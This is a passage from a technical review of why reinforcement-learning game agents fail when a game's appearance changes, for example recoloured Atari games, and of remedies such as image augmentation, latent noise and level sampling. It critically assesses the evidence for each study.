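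At γ = 0.99, the last factor approaches 100 in long episodes. With L_r = L_π = 1 and ϱ = 0.1, the gap could be as large as 10. The full theorem adds terms for differences in the game's rules, differences in its starting states, and the limited number of training episodes.

The derivation compares the two looks along the same sequence of states, but in a real game one wrong jump changes the states that follow. If the game's rules are smooth, allowing for this adds another term proportional to ϱ, which can grow exponentially with episode length. Many games are not smooth, since a one-pixel difference can decide whether the player touches an enemy and dies. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their smoothness assumptions may not hold in general.

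They also conclude that the gap can be small only if the distance is small, but this does not follow from an upper bound, since the vector can move a long way without changing the policy's actions. Nor does a distance of zero show that the agent plays well, because an encoder that gave every image the same vector would produce no gap, yet the agent could not tell one image from another.

To test the theory, Lyu and colleagues compared six training methods on simulated robot tasks by replaying the same trajectories with new colours or video backgrounds. SODA, SVEA and PIE-G, which generalise relatively well, mostly showed smaller changes in both the encoder's vectors and the policy's actions than DrQ, which often fails when appearances change. The vector distances are hard to compare between methods because each encoder has its own scale. For example, multiplying an encoder's output by 10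 and dividing the policy's first layer of weights by 10 leaves every action unchanged but makes the distance ten times larger. The change in actions avoids this problem and is closer to the cause of the gap.

### Simplified Atari games

Changing the game exposes incidental cues more easily than measuring vectors does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) changed Atari games with HackAtari, a program that edits the console's memory during play. It can recolour objects, remove enemies or change how things move. They tested agents trained for 200 million frames on the original games, without further training on the variants.

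In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can use the paddle to judge the ball's height. The experimenters made the opponent stand still whenever the ball moved towards the agent. PPO's score fell from 18 to −15 (the worst possible score is −21). In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, stopping all the cars reduced PPO's score from 31 to about 8.

For comparison, 128 people each played one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original game for 15 minutes and a variant for another 15. Their scores were higher on the variant in 13 games. In Freeway, for example, scores rose from 18 to 36 when the cars were stopped. Even IMPALA, one of the more robust agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

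The comparison favours people in several ways. They always played the variant last, so they had more practice. They could also keep learning while they played it, which the agents could not. The sample instruction page for Freeway told players that the cars would be stopped. Scoring only each person's first attempt at an unannounced variant would be fairer.

Most of the 15 variants also change the rules, the layout or the way objects behave. The clearest purely visual changes are the recoloured player in Boxing and the recoloured paddle and ball in Breakout. The table adds three recolourings that only the agents played.

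| Recolouring | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, red player | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Breakout, red blocks | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | Not tested |
| Freeway, black cars | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 | Not tested |
| River Raid, new colours | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | Not tested |

Random agents scored about the same before and after each recolouring, as expected if only the game's appearance changed. In the recoloured River Raid, a random agent scored 1,476, more than twice the score of either trained agent.

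The human results for recolouring are weak evidence. People lost at Boxing both before and after the change, while a random agent won by about a point. They lost by less after the change, which the study's formula counts as a 53% improvement. The Breakout result is more convincing but still uncertain, because each game had only about eight or nine players on average.

Other agents trained with PPO received binary masks, which show where objects are but not their colours. When the games were recoloured, their scores stayed at 96 in Boxing, went from 259 to 256 in Breakout with the red paddle and ball, and went from 7,958 to 7,850 in River Raid. An agent that knows where the objects are can therefore play the recoloured games about as well as the originals, which suggests that the failures came from the image processing.

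Poor learning may still not explain all of the drops. The PPO agents that play from images receive them in greyscale, so a new colour reaches them only as a change in brightness. A person can easily see a red figure on a green floor, but the two can look almost the same in greyscale. Training a reference agent on the recoloured game would show whether the greyscale images still contain enough information to play well.

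### Whether varied levels produce recognisable features

Atari games are not procedurally generated. An agent that trains on one fixed version of a game can score well without learning to separate an enemy's shape from its colour, so it may be more fragile than an agent that trains on thousands of different levels.

In 2020, *Understanding RL Vision* proposed the related diversity hypothesis, which predicts that an agent's features, the patterns its network responds to, become easier for people to interpret as its training environments become more diverse. As evidence, the article reports a relationship between how interpretable agents were and how well they generalised, but interpretable features might cause better generalisation, or varied levels might produce both. The researchers also tested their interpretation of the CoinRun network by editing it so that the agent could no longer see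 certain hazards, then checking which hazards made it fail. Such edits give stronger evidence about what a feature does than observing that it responds to an enemy.

Later work shows that training has to vary the specific feature in question. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 varied levels, but the agents ignored the coin's position because it was the same in every level. In KAGE-Bench, training with varied background colours did help agents cope with new ones.

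A diagnosis can be useful even when it relies on features that people cannot name. Zelezetsky and colleagues point out that a single principal component can mix scenery with information the agent needs, such as the player's position. The encoder may therefore still represent trees even if researchers find no recognisable "tree detector".

### A diagnostic procedure

The checks below start with the one that takes the least effort. Each compares the same trained agents on the same level seeds, with the same rule for choosing actions.

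1. Score each variant alone. In CrafterOODapp, this means separate evaluations for variants 2, 3 and 4 instead of one that mixes them. If only variant 3 lowers the score, inspect its pictures exactly as the agent receives them, including any shrinking or conversion to greyscale. Then train a reference agent on that variant. If it also plays badly, the new look may hide something the agent needs.

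2. Change one object type at a time. Six objects with three new looks each make 18 evaluations in Crafter. If recolouring only the trees stops the agent from collecting wood, the trees are the problem. Also change things that should not matter, such as the colour of the grass, since a drop there suggests an incidental cue. If no single change does much but all of them together do, start from the fully recoloured game and restore one object at a time.

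3. Inspect the latents, meaning the encoder's vectors, for the object that caused the drop. Save hidden states from ordinary play, draw each one in both looks and compare the vectors and action probabilities. Where the actions differ, train a classifier to find the object in the new vectors. If it fails, the encoder needs to learn the new look. If it succeeds, retrain the policy with the encoder fixed to see whether practice with these vectors is enough. Repeat this for several training runs, which may fail for different reasons.

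## Changing the training to reduce the drop

Researchers have tried to reduce the drop by training the encoder on more varied images, training the policy on unfamiliar vectors, and changing the network, its input or the choice of training levels. Many tested their methods only on new levels of a generated game, where scores may improve for reasons unrelated to appearance.

### Altering the training images

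Image augmentation alters the agent's training images at random and leaves the game alone. It assumes that the best action stays the same after the alteration. For an alteration T and an optimal policy π*, this means

π*(a | T(o)) = π*(a | o)

Shifting or cropping the picture is safe only if it doesn't matter where on the screen things appear. Changing the colours is safe only if they carry no information the player needs, and covering a random rectangle, called a cut-out, is safe only if the player can do without any one part of the image. Otherwise, the change can make a game unplayable. In Heist, each key opens locks of its own colour. Rotating every hue by the same angle keeps keys and locks matched, but turning the image grey could make the colours indistinguishable.

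RAD, a method from 2020, alters the images an agent trains on without changing the learning algorithm. According to *CROP* (Altmann, Ritz and colleagues, 2023), RAD's developers reported faster learning and better scores in unseen environments. *CROP* adds that more varied images are harder to learn from, which can keep training from reaching a good policy.

Cherepanov and colleagues tested augmentation on the eight KAGE-Bench pairs that were hardest for plain PPO. One version used colour cut-outs, which cover random rectangles with random colours. The table shows the average return on the changed appearance, where values closer to zero are better.

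| Change in the evaluation | Plain PPO | PPO with colour cut-outs |
|---|---|---|
| Noise instead of a black background | −1,979 | −304 |
| Purple instead of a black background | −1,489 | −261 |
| Seven shapes identical to the player | −618 | −191 |
| Four point lights | −757 | −535 |
| Highest brightness | −632 | −323 |
| Every hue rotated by 180 degrees | −856 | −683 |
| Bright light in the centre | −1,071 | −577 |
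| Red instead of cyan platforms | −280 | −605 |

Cut-outs helped on seven of the eight pairs, but large losses remained. Agents trained with cut-outs had returns of about −12 on the appearance they trained on. Excluding the two background pairs, their success rate fell from 1.00 in training to between 0.03 and 0.34.

The count of seven out of eight also makes cut-outs look better than they are. Plain PPO succeeded in at most 6% of episodes on those seven pairs, so its success rate had little room to fall. On the eighth pair, platform colour, it succeeded in 32% of episodes, and cut-outs reduced that to 4%. For the hue rotation, success rose only from 1% to 3%, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. Testing the 26 easier pairs as well would show how often cut-outs lower the success rate.

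Part of the benefit may come from better training in general. The agents with cut-outs ran on different code from the plain PPO agents. They all mastered the training appearance, whereas plain PPO's average training success on these pairs was between 0.60 and 0.95. Running plain PPO in the same code would separate the two effects.

The cut-outs may have caused the failure on red platforms. During training, rectangles of other colours appeared all over the image and were never solid ground, so an agent could have learned to ignore anything that wasn't cyan. Nobody has tested this explanation, but one way would be to train agents with both cut-outs and platforms of several colours.

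Four other methods never learned the game, with a training success rate of about 0.01: PPO with random cropping and resizing, and CURL, DrQ and SVEA, which learn from a store of past play. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that shifting or resizing the image destroys the position cues needed to judge the player's distance from a cliff and time its jumps. Cropping also sometimes removed the player from the picture.

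This explanation is more convincing for cropping and resizing than for shifts. Resizing changes the distance in pixels between the player and the cliff, but shifting the whole image does not. CURL, DrQ and SVEA also differ from PPO in how they learn, so their failure may have another cause. Training them without any shifts or crops would help show whether these changes to the images are responsible.

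### Randomising the graphics inside the game

Image augmentation works on the finished image, so it can't easily recolour the enemies without changing anything else. An experimenter who controls the game can recolour them separately by randomising the game's graphics directly. Training on three background pictures in KAGE-Bench was a small-scale version of this randomisation, and it removed the drop in performance on a new background picture.

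*Player-1* (2026) lists settings for randomising 16 games. Objects get one of six hue shifts with equal probability, while the background's hue shifts by at most 10 degrees. The background's lightness follows a triangular distribution that ranges from 0.32 to 1.04 times the original value and peaks at the original value. Only about 7% of draws put the background below half its original lightness, so an agent could do badly on dark backgrounds without losing much of its training score.

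### Adding noise to the encoder's vectors

Zelezetsky and colleagues found that mild visual changes move the encoder's vectors mostly along directions in which they already varied during training. Their remedy, latent space perturbation, adds noise along those directions so that the policy learns to act well on displaced vectors. With PPO, it works as follows:

1. The agent plays with its current policy, without noise, and the program records the encoder's vectors.
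2. The program computes the principal components v_i of these vectors and the standard deviation σ_i along each one. It repeats this regularly, because the encoder changes as it learns.
3. For each policy update, the program sets a strength p_i for each component it will disturb. It then draws a random number ε_i from a standard normal distribution and moves the vector z to

   ẑ = z + Σ_i p_i σ_i ε_i v_i

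4. The rest of the policy computes its action probabilities from ẑ, and PPO updates the network as usual.

If the vectors have a standard deviation of 10 along the first component and 2 along the second, a strength of 0.9 gives noise with standard deviations of 9 and 1.8. The forest agent would learn to swing its axe even when noise has moved the vector for a red tree, and changing the tree's color to blue may move the vector in a similar way. The method can't help if the encoder fails to detect the tree.

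In LSP-Env, where only appearance changed, the method raised the peak average return by up to 20%. Zelezetsky and colleagues name PPO as the baseline in that test but list SAC, a different training method, in their settings.

They also tried five Procgen games, training on 200 levels and evaluating on newly generated ones. Adding the noise improved on plain PPO in all five. It clearly beat nine other methods in Bigfish, slightly beat them in Dodgeball, and roughly matched the best of them in Plunder. In Heist, CTRL, which adds a self-supervised training goal, was clearly better. These comparisons come from learning curves averaged over five runs, and the paper gives no table of final scores.

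The best maximum noise strength was 0.8 in Bigfish and Heist and 1.1 in the other three games. In Bigfish the noise worked best when it started partway through training, but in Heist, Jumper and Plunder it worked best when it stopped partway through. If the experimenters chose these settings by their scores on the evaluation levels, the results are a best case, like those from KAGE-Bench's best checkpoints.

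Zelezetsky and colleagues conclude that the timing of the noise matters less than its strength, but their results vary too much to rule out an effect of timing. They compared six schedules at a strength of 1.0. After nine million steps, the average return ranged from 14 (standard deviation 28) for constant noise to 56 (standard deviation 9) for noise that gradually increased.

The sensitivity test suggests a way to choose the noise strength without looking at the evaluation appearances. The best noise tended to be weaker in games where moving the vector along the first component changed the action probabilities more. The correlation was −0.68, but with five games a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in five.

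In a control with equal noise in every direction, the agents did worse than with no noise. This shows that the amount of noise should depend on the direction, but not that the leading components are special. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in all 256 directions swamps the directions that barely varied in training. A fairer control would scale the noise in each direction to its natural spread, or add the same total amount of noise in random directions.

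The method made training about 9% slower and used about 11% more memory. Its advantage shrank under the harsher changes, such as inverted colours, that moved the vectors in new directions.

A related method, *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026), trains an agent to predict the same future vectors from altered images as from nearly unaltered ones. It beat the next-best method by 3.4% and 43.6% on two sets of continuous-control tasks, which involve simulated bodies and robot arms rather than games.

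### Changing the network or its input

A better network can improve scores on new levels, as the deeper CoinRun network did. *Impoola* (2025) adds average pooling to the end of Impala-CNN, a common encoder for Procgen. Impala-CNN outputs 32 grids of 8 by 8 numbers, and each unit in the next layer has a separate weight for each of these 2,048 numbers. Average pooling replaces each grid with its mean, leaving 32 numbers. A next layer of 256 units then needs 8,192 weights instead of 524,288, and it responds in much the same way wherever an object appears.

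*Impoola* compares the two designs on Procgen's training levels and on held-out ones. Those scores don't measure whether pooling helps with new colours, and there is little reason to expect it to, because a filter that responds only to red will miss a blue tree whether or not the network averages its output. Zelezetsky and colleagues also credit stacking several frames and widening the network with reducing gaps, citing Cobbe and colleagues and a 2024 paper on Procgen by Jesson and Jiang. Held-out Procgen levels have the same limitation as evidence about whether these changes help with new appearances.

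More direct evidence supports changing the agent's input. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation* (2025) tests agents in ViZDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom. Semantic segmentation labels each pixel with the kind of thing it belongs to, such as a wall or an enemy. When the experimenters changed the wall textures on the training map, the average number of kills fell by 11% for an agent that saw only the ordinary image, 5% for one with labels computed during play, and 1% for one that also received perfect labels.

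This test changed only the appearance, not the map. It also shows the weakness of the approach, which is that the labels have to stay correct when the textures change. When the floor textures were changed as well, the score of the agent with perfect labels fell to about the level of the one with computed labels. The agent with perfect labels still received the ordinary image and had probably continued to rely on it. In the earlier Atari tests, agents given only object masks kept nearly all of their scores after recolouring.

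Altmann and colleagues go further and remove parts of the observation, such as everything beyond a certain distance from the player. Their tests change the layout of small grid worlds, so they provide little evidence about how agents would cope with new colours.

Another option is to let the agent continue learning after the change. *AXIOM* (2025) changes the colours or shapes in ten simple games halfway through 10,000 steps of training. BBF, a neural-network agent designed to learn from little play, appeared unaffected by either change. That result reflects both robustness and relearning, so it can't be compared with the score of an agent whose training has ended. The score in the first episodes after the change, before any further learning, would be comparable.

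### Choosing which levels to train on

Training usually picks levels at random. Adaptive sampling instead picks more often the levels from which the agent seems likely to learn. Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this can reduce memorisation. They use a bound on the gap between training levels and new ones:

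gap ≤ √(2D² × MI / |L|)

D is the range of possible returns, |L| is the number of training levels, and MI is the mutual information between the agent and the levels. MI measures how well the level being played can be identified from the agent's internal vectors. With 200 equally likely levels and an agent that recognises every one, MI is ln 200, or about 5.3, and the gap can be at most 23% of the range of returns. Reducing MI to a quarter of that value would halve the limit.

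An agent trained with PPO also learns to predict its future reward. Levels differ in how much reward the agent can expect, so it can predict perfectly only if it recognises each level. If levels with large prediction errors are sampled more often, the agent therefore gets less practice on levels it already recognises.

Garcin and colleagues tested ways of choosing training levels on Procgen, using 200 levels and 25 million steps. Sampling levels by prediction error improved training scores slightly and scores on new levels more. Choosing levels directly for low mutual information produced the smallest gap between the two scores, but training suffered so much that the agents did not benefit overall. They point out that destroying all the information in the training data would reduce the gap to zero but make the agent equally bad on all levels.

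SSED adds new training levels, generated by a model trained on the existing ones. On held-out levels it achieved 1.25 times the return of the next-best method, and on harder versions of the task two to three times as much. The new levels have to resemble the existing ones. In one example from the paper that introduced SSED, pale green tiles lead to the goal, so a generator that scattered them at random would teach the agent to ignore a useful cue.

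*Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) applies adaptive sampling inside a world model, a network trained on recordings of earlier play to generate the game's images and rewards. Güzel and colleagues tested it on new levels of seven Procgen games. A world model can generate only the variety it has learned from its recordings, so it may never produce a colour missing from them.

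None of these level-sampling results isolates the effect of appearance. The bound also assumes that training and evaluation levels come from the same distribution, so it does not cover changes in how often each appearance occurs or appearances not seen in training. Adaptive sampling, like regret-based selection, could still help with rare appearances if the generator produces levels dominated by them.

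### Agents built on pretrained models

A vision model trained on millions of varied images might already recognise a tree in any colour, but a policy trained on the model's output vectors could still receive unfamiliar ones when a game's appearance changes. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the output vectors of six large vision models changed under nine kinds of common image edit, such as compression and changes in brightness. The models were generally not robust, and the edits also lowered accuracy on tasks that used the vectors. Further training improved robustness.

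*VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) comes closer to a test in games. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, scores stored pieces of play, and a separate agent trains more often on those with high scores. The experimenters changed only the images shown to the vision-language model. One version swapped pictures so that, for example, keys looked like lava, and another replaced every object with an abstract pattern. Both changes slowed the agent's learning and lowered its final success rate.

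Making a key look like lava contradicts what the model learned in pretraining, while giving it an abstract pattern only keeps the model from using that knowledge. An ordinary recolouring, such as a blue tree, may do neither. A test of a pretrained agent would need to separate these three cases.

In *Where It Breaks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to play Pac-Man in mazes that varied in layout and size but not in texture. They first trained the model to transcribe screenshots as text maps. After training on mazes of one size, it transcribed 48% of 531 test screenshots without an error. Training on several sizes raised this to 76%, and the model correctly transcribed 84% of screenshots from mazes of unseen sizes.

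In a separate experiment, the model played from a text description of the maze. It cleared 77 of 96 games on new mazes at the difficulty it had trained on, but none of 96 at the next difficulty, where the mazes had a different size and structure and 192 pellets instead of 118. The model was given no image, so it can't have failed by misreading one. A pretrained agent that fails in a recoloured game may likewise plan poorly, so an experimenter should first check that it plays the original version reliably.

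Neither study changed a game's graphics while a pretrained model was playing it. A direct test would give the same agent the same levels with the original and the changed graphics, and also the correct map in text. If the text restored the agent's score, the problem would be in how it reads the image.

### Choosing a remedy

If the experimenter knows which appearances the agent will meet, the simplest remedy is to include them in training. They may not need a large share, since 4% of each variant was about enough for PPO-CNN in CrafterOODapp. The experimenter can start with a few percent, score each variant separately and raise the share of those with lower scores. If only the frequencies of the training appearances will change, adjusting their shares is enough.

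Sometimes the experimenter knows what will change but not how, for instance that a game update will recolour the enemies but not which colours it will use. Randomising the enemies' colours in the game's own graphics is then better than randomising the whole image, because it preserves useful colours elsewhere. Keeping some enemy colours out of training lets the experimenter check whether the agent copes with new ones.

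Choosing a remedy is much harder when the shift is unknown. Colour cut-outs and latent noise have the best evidence from appearance-only tests in games, but the cut-outs made one pair much worse and the noise needed tuning. An experimenter can tune a remedy on some kinds of change, such as backgrounds and filters, and then test it on others, such as lighting and platform colours. Tuning and testing on the same changes shows only how well the remedy works when the shift is known.

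Such a test is practical for a small game. At about 1.5 hours per run, ten runs on each of KAGE-Bench's eight hardest pairs take about 120 processor-hours per method. Adding some easier pairs would reveal harm that doesn't show up on the hardest ones. The comparison should include plain PPO in the same code, and PPO trained on more varied graphics for the same number of steps, since a new method is worth its extra complexity only if it beats both. The worst result among the pairs deserves as much attention as the average, because an unknown shift could be one where the remedy makes performance worse.
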